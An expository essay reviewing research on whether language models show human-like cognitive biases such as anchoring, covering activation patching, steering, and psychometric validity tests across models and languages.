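Other studies have found less bias in reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 had the lowest anchoring scores in SynAnchors. Knipper and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, were less affected by framing than most models, but did not show a similar advantage on other biases. However, the models in these comparisons also differ in size and knowledge.

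Huang and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by giving the same model different instructions. One prompt had the model set out a standard for judging the question and then answer with that standard in mind. With this prompt, the share of comparison questions on which the model was anchored fell from 38% to 19% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 43% to 35% for Qwen2.5 7B. On the slot-machine questions, however, the share rose from 29% to 33% for Llama and from 35% to 50% for Qwen. Telling the models to think carefully made no difference to Llama on the comparison questions and slightly increased anchoring in Qwen.

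Reasoning can strengthen the influence of an irrelevant feature, such as an option's position. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured position bias in four small models with and without written reasoning, and the bias was further from zero with reasoning in all four. The estimate rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B and went from 0.31 to −1.14 for Qwen3 8B, which switched to favoring the opposite position. Choices generally became more consistent when the models reasoned. A model may choose an option early in its reasoning because of the option's position, and then give reasons for it.

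These results suggest that the content of reasoning matters more than its length. Kraishan also found weak evidence for this. When Kraishan prompted models to restate every number before answering, anchoring fell on all five items. The average drop was only 0.015, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect, and the result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

A model's written reasoning is limited evidence of how an anchor affected its answer, because the model can mention a number in order to reject it, or use it without mentioning it. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 explicitly mentioned the anchor less often on questions where Huang and colleagues found no anchoring. But Kraishan cites earlier work in which reasoning models usually did not acknowledge the hints that had changed their answers.

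Written reasoning may reduce a model's bias by helping it recall more facts about the quantity it is estimating, so even a clear reduction would not establish that the model has a human-like second system.

### Pretraining or later training

Models might acquire biases while learning to predict text, or later, when developers train them to follow instructions. Earlier research found stronger biases in instruction-tuned models than in their base models, which suggests the biases come from the later stage. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this by training two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both their own instruction data and each other's. They trained each combination with three random seeds and measured 32 biases, using Malberg and colleagues' tests for 30 of them.

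If biases come from the instruction data, models trained on the same instructions should have similar patterns of bias. If biases come from pretraining, the similarity should instead be between models that started from the same weights.

Pretraining mattered more than instruction data. The silhouette score, which is 1 when groups are completely distinct and about 0 when the grouping is meaningless, was 0.104 when models were grouped by pretraining, 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 at random. Pretraining was also the better grouping for publicly available versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. This second result matters because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining, so a difference between them could come from either.

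Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases. Their comparison supports ranking pretraining first, but the models group only weakly by pretraining, with a score of 0.104. On average, models with different pretraining were only about 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining.

The base models' scores also complicate the idea that pretraining installs a bias. One test measured belief bias, in which the believability of a conclusion affects whether someone accepts an argument as valid. For valid arguments, both base models scored close to zero, but after instruction tuning T5 scored +0.50 and OLMo −0.32. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most versions of each model kept the same sign. So pretraining seems to influence which bias a model develops during instruction tuning, even if the bias is barely detectable beforehand.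 The researchers call this influence a latent bias, but they inferred it from the later scores and did not observe it in the network.

Chance also played a part. Bias scores averaged over three seeds correlated with those of the original instruction-tuned model at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Some of the mismatch could come from the training method, which saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights. The experiment covered only instruction tuning, so it provides no evidence on how preference alignment or reinforcement learning affects the biases of current models.

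Knowing the stage of training at which a bias arises doesn't show how the model produces it. Pretraining text includes everyday human estimates, which may be anchored, and thousands of descriptions of anchoring experiments. To separate these influences, researchers could pretrain small models on text with and without the descriptions. If the models trained without them still showed anchoring, imitation of published results could not be the explanation.

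### Tracing an anchor through the network

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention components move information between tokens and feed-forward components process the information at each token. The numbers these components produce are called activations.

Activation patching tests which activations cause an effect. A researcher runs the model on a prompt with an anchor and on a matching prompt without it, and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the anchored prompt again, but replaces one activation with its value from the run without the anchor. Suppose that without the anchor, the correct option's logit is 3 points higher than that of the anchor's option, and that with the anchor, it is only 1 point higher. If replacing one activation raises this lead from 1 to 1.5, it restores 0.5 of the 2 points lost, which reverses 25% of the anchor's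 effect.

Huang and colleagues used this method on Llama 3.1 8B, with ten questions on which the model had already shown anchoring. Activations at the anchor and at the words "higher" and "lower" in the comparison questions affected the estimate, but only in roughly the first half of the network. The model's own answer to the comparison ("Higher" or "Lower") had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that anchoring is shallow.

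That conclusion is based on only ten questions and one model, and an early effect is not necessarily shallow. Once attention has copied information from the anchor's position to later positions in the text, changing the activation at the original position makes little difference, even if the copied number still influences the answer.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, examined how information about the anchor travels through the model. They used 100 questions from human anchoring studies, each with nine possible answers and a sentence about a slot machine. The control prompts replaced the slot machine's number with X's of the same token length, so the sentence itself could not explain any difference. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

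Patching every connection separately would take too many runs, so the researchers used attribution patching, which estimates all the effects together. For each connection, it multiplies the change in activation between the two prompts by how sensitive the answer is to that activation. The researchers then set the highest-ranked connections to their values from the control prompt and the rest to their values from the anchored prompt. If those few connections carry the anchor's effect, the model should answer almost as if it had not seen the anchor.

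The top 5% of connections recovered 92% of the low anchor's effect in the base Qwen model, but only 41% in the instruction-tuned Llama. About two thirds of the top connections were the same for low and high anchors. Connections found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other, so each model seems to process both kinds similarly.

Base and instruction-tuned versions shared about two thirds of their top connections, but when the researchers applied the ranking from the instruction-tuned Qwen to the base model, recovery for low anchors fell from 92% to 29%. The important connections were in the middle and later layers in Qwen, and in earlier layers in Llama. If two models of similar size can anchor through pathways in different layers, similar behavior in a model and a person is weak evidence of a shared process.

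These findings are causal and go well beyond a shift in average answers. But Owusu and colleagues traced the competition between the correct option and the anchor's option, and for high anchors in the instruction-tuned Llama, this measure correlated at only 0.18 with the shift in the model's average estimate. And because the anchor was always one of the nine options, the pathways might favor any answer that repeats a number from the prompt. Researchers could test this by leaving the anchor out of the options. If nearby values still became more likely, the pathways would be doing more than copying.

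### Steering away from bias

Researchers can also try to control a bias by changing a model's activations. *CogBias* looked for activation patterns linked to four families of bias in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The prompts came in pairs, one encouraging the model to trust a mental shortcut and the other warning against it. A simple classifier identified which prompt the model had received from its activations, with an average accuracy of 97.8%.

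An earlier version of the test scored more than 99%, but the classifier was only detecting whether the prompt contained a debiasing instruction. Both prompts in each revised pair contain instructions and have the same structure, but their wording still differs. For example, one says past cases "often provide" guidance and the other says they "do not reliably" provide it. The classifier may therefore be detecting what the prompt recommends rather than whether the model's judgment is biased.

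For steering, the researchers averaged the difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt and subtracted a multiple of it while the model answered:

new activation = old activation − strength × average difference

With the best settings, the share of biased answers fell by 26% to 32%, but the controls weaken the evidence that the pattern causes the bias. Random patterns also reduced bias, and the learned ones did only 1.6% better. Patterns learned from one family of bias worked about as well on the others. Many kinds of disturbance may make a model less responsive to the prompt, including the part that triggers the bias. When the researchers steered against judgment biases, Qwen's accuracy on other tasks fell by 19 percentage points, which also suggests a broad disruption, although Llama's fell by less than one point.

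*CogBias* likens the biases that needed stronger steering to errors of fast thinking, and the others to response patterns that deliberation can override. The controls undermine this comparison, because the amount of disturbance needed to change an answer is weak evidence of how the model reached it. The paper's limitations section states that it uses "cognitive bias" to describe behavior, without making any claim about underlying cognitive processes.

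### From a cause in the model to a human process

Patching can show that a set of connections causes a model's estimate to move towards an anchor. To show that the model anchors as people do, researchers would also need to know what those connections compute. The competing explanations of human anchoring make different predictions about this:

| Explanation in people | What should happen in the model | Possible test |
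|---|---|---|
| They adjust from the anchor and stop too soon | An intermediate estimate starts near the anchor and moves away | Cut the computation short and see whether anchoring increases |
| They recall facts that fit the anchor | Facts consistent with the anchor become more influential | Suppress those facts and see whether the shift shrinks |
| They take the anchor as a hint | The anchor's influence depends on how the model represents its source | Swap activations between prompts with random and reliable sources |

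The bridge question shows how the second test might work. Comparing the number of bridges with 120 should strengthen the influence of facts such as the city's wide river and many canals. If patching removed that change and the estimate fell back towards 57, the model would resemble people as Strack and Mussweiler describe them. If the estimate stayed at 73 after patching, the anchor must have affected the answer in some other way.

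A positive result on the third test would support the hint explanation, but hints can also influence a sensible estimator. The swap would be most informative in a model that relies on reliable numbers and largely ignores random ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed that pattern most clearly in Jhang's experiment, but its weights are not public, so outside researchers would have to find the same pattern in an open-weight model before trying the swap.

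## When a bias score can be read as a human-like trait

Psychologists mostly decide whether a score reflects a trait such as anxiety by looking at how scores on different tests relate to each other. They seldom know the process behind the trait, and they cannot patch a brain the way researchers patch a network. Researchers can examine language models' test scores in the same way, including those of commercial models whose weights are secret.

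### What the reading predicts

Calling a model prone to anchoring implies more than a high score on one anchoring task. The model should also score high on other anchoring tasks, which psychologists call convergent evidence. Across models, anchoring scores should correlate only weakly with measures of unrelated things, which is discriminant evidence. Suppose scores on one anchoring test correlate at 0.6 with scores on a second, but also at 0.6 with how often the models repeat any number in a prompt. The first test may then just measure repetition.

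To say that people and models have the same trait, researchers also need the items to work the same way in both groups. Suppose 100 people and 100 calls to a model answer two anchoring items. In one, the anchor is the number on a lottery ticket, and in the other it is a stranger's guess. The table shows how many answers land close to the anchor:

| Respondents | Lottery ticket | Stranger's guess | Total |
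|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Model | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The totals are equal, but the ticket has almost no effect on the model's answers, while the guess almost fully determines them. If both items measured one trait in the same way in both groups, the group with more of the trait would score higher on both. The model scores lower on one item and higher on the other, so a difference in a single trait cannot explain the pattern.

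The condition that fails in this example is measurement invariance. It holds if respondents with the same level of the trait have the same chance of each answer to each item, whichever group they belong to. In the usual statistical model,

item score = a + b × trait + error

where b is how strongly the item responds to the trait, and a is the expected score when the trait is at zero. Full invariance requires both groups to have the same traits, with the same a and b for every item. If only a differs, comparing the groups' averages is misleading, but correlations with other tests can still be meaningful. Statisticians estimate a and b from the way answers vary across many respondents, so the method needs a population whose members differ.

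### Bias as a trait in people

Even in people, an effect on a group's average doesn't necessarily reflect a personal trait. If a high anchor raised everyone's estimate by 20, the effect would replicate perfectly, but nobody would be more prone to it than anyone else.

*What intelligence tests miss*, an article for the British Psychological Society, reports that Keith Stanovich and Richard West's research group found anchoring, framing and conjunction effects to be largely independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one condition. In that design no participant has an individual bias score, so researchers can only check whether the effect is larger in one group than in another.

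An individual score requires the same person to answer in both conditions, but as *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases* (2015) notes, someone who sees both versions of a framing problem may realize that the answers are supposed to match. The researchers rewrote the classic tasks to reduce such problems and made two tests of the same biases. The two tests produced inconsistent patterns of correlation, and returning to the traditional tasks did not fix this. Even the link between bias scores and the Cognitive Reflection Test changed with the version.

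Different biases also tend to be only weakly related in people. *The persistence of cognitive biases in financial decisions across economic groups* (2023) tested 3,346 people for ten biases and found an average of about three per person. Apart from overplacement and overestimation, the biases were not highly correlated, so the study analyzed each one separately instead of combining them into an index.

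Unreliable tests can also produce weak correlations, in both people and models. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.4, a true correlation of 0.8 between the traits they measure would appear as only 0.32. Berthet and de Gardelle (2023), in *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, found 108 studies that together measured individual differences in 41 biases, and concluded that some biases still lack a reliable test. They treat the number of underlying traits as an open question.

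The best evidence for a trait comes from a broader measure. In 2007 Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff published a seven-part test of adult decision-making competence, which included resistance to framing, resistance to sunk costs, and the match between confidence and accuracy. UBC Sauder's *Adult - Decision Making Competence* lists correlations between test scores and self-reported outcomes of real decisions (r = 0.29) and a spontaneous style of deciding (r = −0.29), but no reliable link to an intuitive or dependent style. The scores account for about 8% of the variation in outcomes, which is modest but useful for a paper-and-pencil test. *Robustness of Adult Decision-Making Competence* followed people who took a youth version at 19 and the adult version at 30, and its results supported the measures and the construct.

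However, none of the seven parts measures anchoring, and the overall score may partly reflect intelligence. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne et al., 2021) notes that measures of rationality correlate positively with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This is consistent with Stanovich and West's finding, because an intelligent participant who sees both conditions has a chance to notice the inconsistency.

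A model that shows anchoring but no framing effect is not set apart from people, since many people have one bias without the other. It is fairer to call a model's bias human-like only if different tests of that bias agree.

### Twelve models on sixteen questions

Bini and colleagues gave twelve models, released between 2022 and 2024, sixteen questions from classic research. Six concerned preferences, such as choices between gambles, and ten concerned beliefs, such as estimates of probability. Each model answered each question 100 times at a temperature of 0.5. The researchers classed each answer as rational, human-like (matching the usual human departure from rationality), or neither.

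The four advanced large models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B) were 27 percentage points more likely than older models of similar scale to give human-like answers to preference questions, but 33 points less likely to do so on belief questions. They were 41 points more likely to answer belief questions rationally. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions and answered all ten belief questions correctly.

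Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback pushes models towards human preferences, while more data and computation help them find correct answers. Both ideas are plausible, and neither requires a trait of human-likeness that grows or shrinks as models improve. The standards for the two groups of questions also differ. Judging a conjunction more probable than one of its parts is a logical error, whereas preferring a certain $500 to an even chance of $1,000 can violate the theory only in combination with other choices.

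The belief questions allow a small test of convergence, because three of them measured the same bias, neglect of sample size. One asked which of two hospitals has more days on which over 60% of births are boys, one asked about the average height of groups of 25 and 100 men, and one asked about drawing beads from urns. Another two questions measured overconfidence. These are the percentages of human-like answers:

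| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size: hospitals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sample size: heights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Sample size: urns | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overprecision | 49 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overestimation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Anchoring | 0 | 57 | 0 | 100 |

GPT-4 neglected sample size only in the urn question, and Llama only in the height question. A researcher who asked just one of these questions would have called one model biased and the other rational, and the other question would have reversed that result. Llama's overconfidence looks more consistent, but it was tested with only two questions. Repeating each question 100 times adds little, because all 100 answers fell into the same category in 52 of the 64 combinations of large model and question.

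A forecasting task also raises doubts about whether rational beliefs are a stable property of a model. The models saw a chart of a random series and predicted later values. People tend to expect such a series to stay near its latest value for longer than it does. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro largely avoided this mistake when predicting one step ahead, but made it at five steps. Telling them more about how the series worked increased their bias, although the same information had made no difference to people in the original study.

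### When the parts of a test do not hang together

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, examined the internal structure of models' answers more directly. They used two personality questionnaires rather than bias tasks because psychologists know how the questionnaire items relate to each other in people. One measures six broad traits, including honesty-humility, and the other measures "dark" traits such as sadistic cruelty. They collected answers from 365 people in the United Kingdom and from about 400 calls each to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, in versions from 2023 and early 2024.

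The researchers tested how well the six expected traits fit each set of answers. The fit was mediocre for people. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the calculation produced correlations above 1, which are impossible, and for GPT-4 it never reached a solution. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every call, which ruled out the analysis. When the researchers let the data determine the groupings, the first factor in both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, where agreeing indicates less of the trait. A habit of agreeing or disagreeing regardless of content would produce such a factor.

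The team could not run a formal test of measurement invariance, because that test first requires the expected structure to appear in each group.

GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty on average, which could mislead someone choosing a model. Its cruelty scores also rose with its honesty-humility scores (r = 0.40), whereas in people they fell (r = −0.33). GPT-4's correlation was −0.22, which could be evidence that the test works or a result of varying the temperature. Peereboom and colleagues drew a different temperature for each call, and higher temperatures tend to pull extreme answers towards the middle of a scale. If a model usually scores high on honesty and low on cruelty, higher temperatures would lower the first score and raise the second, producing a negative correlation without any trait. The factor analysis still produced no sensible structure when repeated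 at fixed temperatures, so varying the temperature does not explain that failure.

A harder problem is that the analysis treats calls to one model as a population of individuals. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that a model might instead resemble a single person, in which case no factor analysis of its calls could recover the structure. They argue that honesty and cruelty should still be negatively related, but this doesn't follow, because one person's answers need not vary from moment to moment in the same way that people differ from each other. The study is good evidence that the questionnaires do not work for these models as they do for people, but weaker evidence for the suggestion that the models may have no such traits.

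### The same bias in three languages

A bias that belongs to a model should persist when the task is translated. In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in August 2025, in English, Hebrew and Russian, along with 169 people. Two tasks measured availability by asking whether "yes" or "no" is the more common word, and whether R is more often the first or the third letter of a word. A third task measured confirmation bias by adapting Wason's card problem to a passport check.

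GPT-4o's accuracy varied widely by language. On the yes-or-no question, it was right in 3% of its answers in English, 84% in Hebrew and 92% in Russian. On the passport task, it did well in English and Hebrew but was right only 45% of the time in Russian, while the other two models were right at least 95% of the time in every language. Grander and colleagues conclude that a model's performance in one language is a poor predictor of its performance in another.

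The two availability items also provide a real case of similar totals with different patterns. Each group gave 58 answers per item:

| Respondents | Correct, yes or no | Correct, letter R | Total correct (of 116) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Hebrew | 39 | 14 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, English | 11 | 42 | 53 |
| People, English | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| GPT-4o, English | 2 | 34 | 36 |

The totals in the first two rows are identical, though the languages differ. The last two rows compare people and a model in the same language. GPT-4o did worse than people on one item and much better on the other, so its answers cannot come from a single tendency to rely on availability that works the same way in people and the model.

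The translated items are not equivalent either. The Hebrew word for "no" also means "not", so it is far more common than "yes". Russian has a separate word for "not", and "yes" was more common than "no" in the researchers' corpus. A respondent who always said "yes" would therefore be right in Russian and wrong in English and Hebrew, without any change in bias. That could explain GPT-4o's results in English and Russian, but not in Hebrew.

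A wrong answer to the letter question may reflect a model's trouble with spelling rather than the ease of recalling words that begin with R, because models process tokens that often contain several letters. Grander and colleagues also told the models, but not the people, to ignore any knowledge of well-known puzzles and psychological tests. Because each task had only one item, the study cannot separate the effect of language on a bias from its effect on responses to that particular item.

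### What a set of models is a sample of

Researchers can also treat each model, rather than each call, as an individual. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One dimension explained 47.1% of the variance, and 32 of the 45 scores correlated with it above 0.5 in absolute value, including scores from tests of empathy, mindfulness and the need for definite answers. A single dimension should explain much less if the questionnaires measured 45 separate things in models. The result is a failure of discriminant evidence, since models that differ on one test tend to differ on many of the others for the same reason.

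The reason seems to be partly how readily a model endorses statements about feelings and bodily sensations, and partly how socially desirable the statements are. These and four other properties that human raters judged explained 22% of the variation in how strongly items related to the dimension. The 47.1% may overstate the problem for ordinary scores, because the researchers weighted each questionnaire's items by the main pattern of differences between models instead of scoring them in the standard way. This weighting favors any response habit that appears across all the tests.

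With bias tests, model size could play a similar role. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the main factor behind a large set of benchmark scores was largely a stand-in for model size. Nothing comparable exists in people. Suppose scores for anchoring and for neglect of sample size both correlate at −0.7 with size, and at 0.49 with each other. The correlation that remains after accounting for size is

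(r_AN − r_AS × r_NS) / √((1 − r_AS²) × (1 − r_NS²)) = (0.49 − 0.49) / 0.51 = 0

where A is anchoring, N is neglect of sample size and S is model size. The apparent convergence would come entirely from the fact that larger models make fewer errors of both kinds. Removing the influence of size is not always right, though. If training a larger model weakens a real disposition that both tests measure, the adjustment removes the very differences the researcher wants to study. Kearns's own statistical model lets size affect underlying capabilities, which in turn affect the scores.

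Models are also related to each other, because developers build several from one base, train small models on the output of large ones, and use much of the same web text. A sample of fifty models may therefore provide far fewer than fifty independent cases. Biologists have the same problem when they compare species that inherited features from a common ancestor. They correct for it with a family tree, but outsiders rarely know how commercial models are related.

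Even models in the same family can score very differently. On Plisiecki and colleagues' main dimension, GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.3, the lowest of any model. Lin concludes that language models are neither like individual participants nor like populations of independently varying people, so researchers have to justify their statistical assumptions in each case. A correlation across fifty models describes the products that companies happened to release. It is useful for choosing among them, but it does not show that any one of them has a disposition.

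### One anchoring result, four views

Researchers disagree about whether to apply human constructs to models at all. Bini and colleagues' anchoring question is a good test of their positions. It recreated the wheel of fortune experiment but asked for both estimates in a single prompt, one after the wheel stopped on 10 and one after it stopped on 65. Llama 3 70B gave a human-like answer in all 100 calls and Claude 3 Opus in 57, while GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro never did.

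**Machine psychology** treats models as participants in psychological experiments and looks for regularities in their behavior. The best argument for it is practical. Someone who asks Llama to estimate the cost of a repair needs to know whether an irrelevant number in the prompt will shift the estimate, whatever the cause, and billions of weights are hard to analyze directly. On this view, "anchoring" can be a name for the shift. But the name also leads readers to expect other findings from research on people, such as a weaker effect on familiar subjects, and researchers would have to test those separately.

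**Lin's framework** accepts psychological labels on condition that the evidence grows with the claim. It distinguishes four uses of a model, which would apply to Llama as follows:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Llama can detect anchoring in people's written estimates | accuracy against human coders, under several prompts |
| Llama is prone to anchoring | agreement among anchoring tasks, weak links to unrelated habits, controls for wording |
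| Llama can simulate how people anchor | a match with the size and spread of human shifts that survives rewording |
| Llama helps explain human anchoring | evidence that its internal process is informative about the human one |

One hundred answers to one prompt do not meet even the second standard.

Lin also proposes replacing human constructs with computational analogs, which keep a construct's role in a theory without assuming that models work as people do. For anchoring, the analog could be the excess weight a model gives to a number that the prompt identifies as random. Some measures designed for models have done better than human questionnaires. In one study Lin cites, a test based on models' reactions to neutral words correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text they later wrote. However, an analog can be circular. Saying that Llama follows random numbers because it gives them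 excess weight explains nothing, so the analog has to predict something else, such as mistakes caused by irrelevant figures in a business report.

Researchers in **comparative cognition**, the study of how the minds of different species compare, warn against both crediting a subject with an ability it lacks and overlooking one it has. The horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its handler's posture. Lin describes a similar case in which Llama 2 70B beat both people and GPT-4 on a test of recognizing social blunders, apparently because it tended to assume that characters did not know things. When researchers added stories in which the character did know, it failed to adjust. Tests can also be unfair to the respondent. Critics of a well-known study of reasoning failures pointed out that some of its river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models could not have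 passed.

Both warnings apply to the anchoring question. The prompt included the instruction to estimate "by moving upward or downward from this number", so Llama may only have been following it. GPT-4's result is also ambiguous. African countries make up about 28% of the United Nations, a figure GPT-4 may have learned in training, and because both numbers appeared in one prompt, it could easily keep its two estimates consistent. Tversky and Kahneman's participants saw only one number each. A fair comparison would either give people both questions together or give models each question in a separate call.

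Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin argue that similar behavior is weak evidence of similar cognition. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) describes their example of two clocks that look the same from outside, although one is digital and the other analog. A network that is a good model of human cognition should behave as people do, but a network that behaves as people do may not be a good model, since many different systems can produce the same behavior. A mismatch is more informative because it is evidence against the model. Llama's 100 human-like answers therefore don't show that it is a model of human estimation. GPT-4's lack of such answers would count against it as a model if the test had been fair.

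A single matching result is weak evidence that a model and people share a process. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that Llama and people do. A shared process would produce this anchoring result with a probability of 0.9, but without one, copying, taking the number as a hint, or following the instruction would still produce it with a combined probability of 0.6. By Bayes' rule, the 10% rises only to about 14%. Suppose instead that the model matches people in detail across many new tasks, errors included, and that this has a probability of 0.5 under a shared process and 0.02 otherwise. The 10% then rises to about 74%. Both calculations depend on whether the researcher has thought of the rival explanations, and nobody has a complete list of the ways a language model could come to follow a number.
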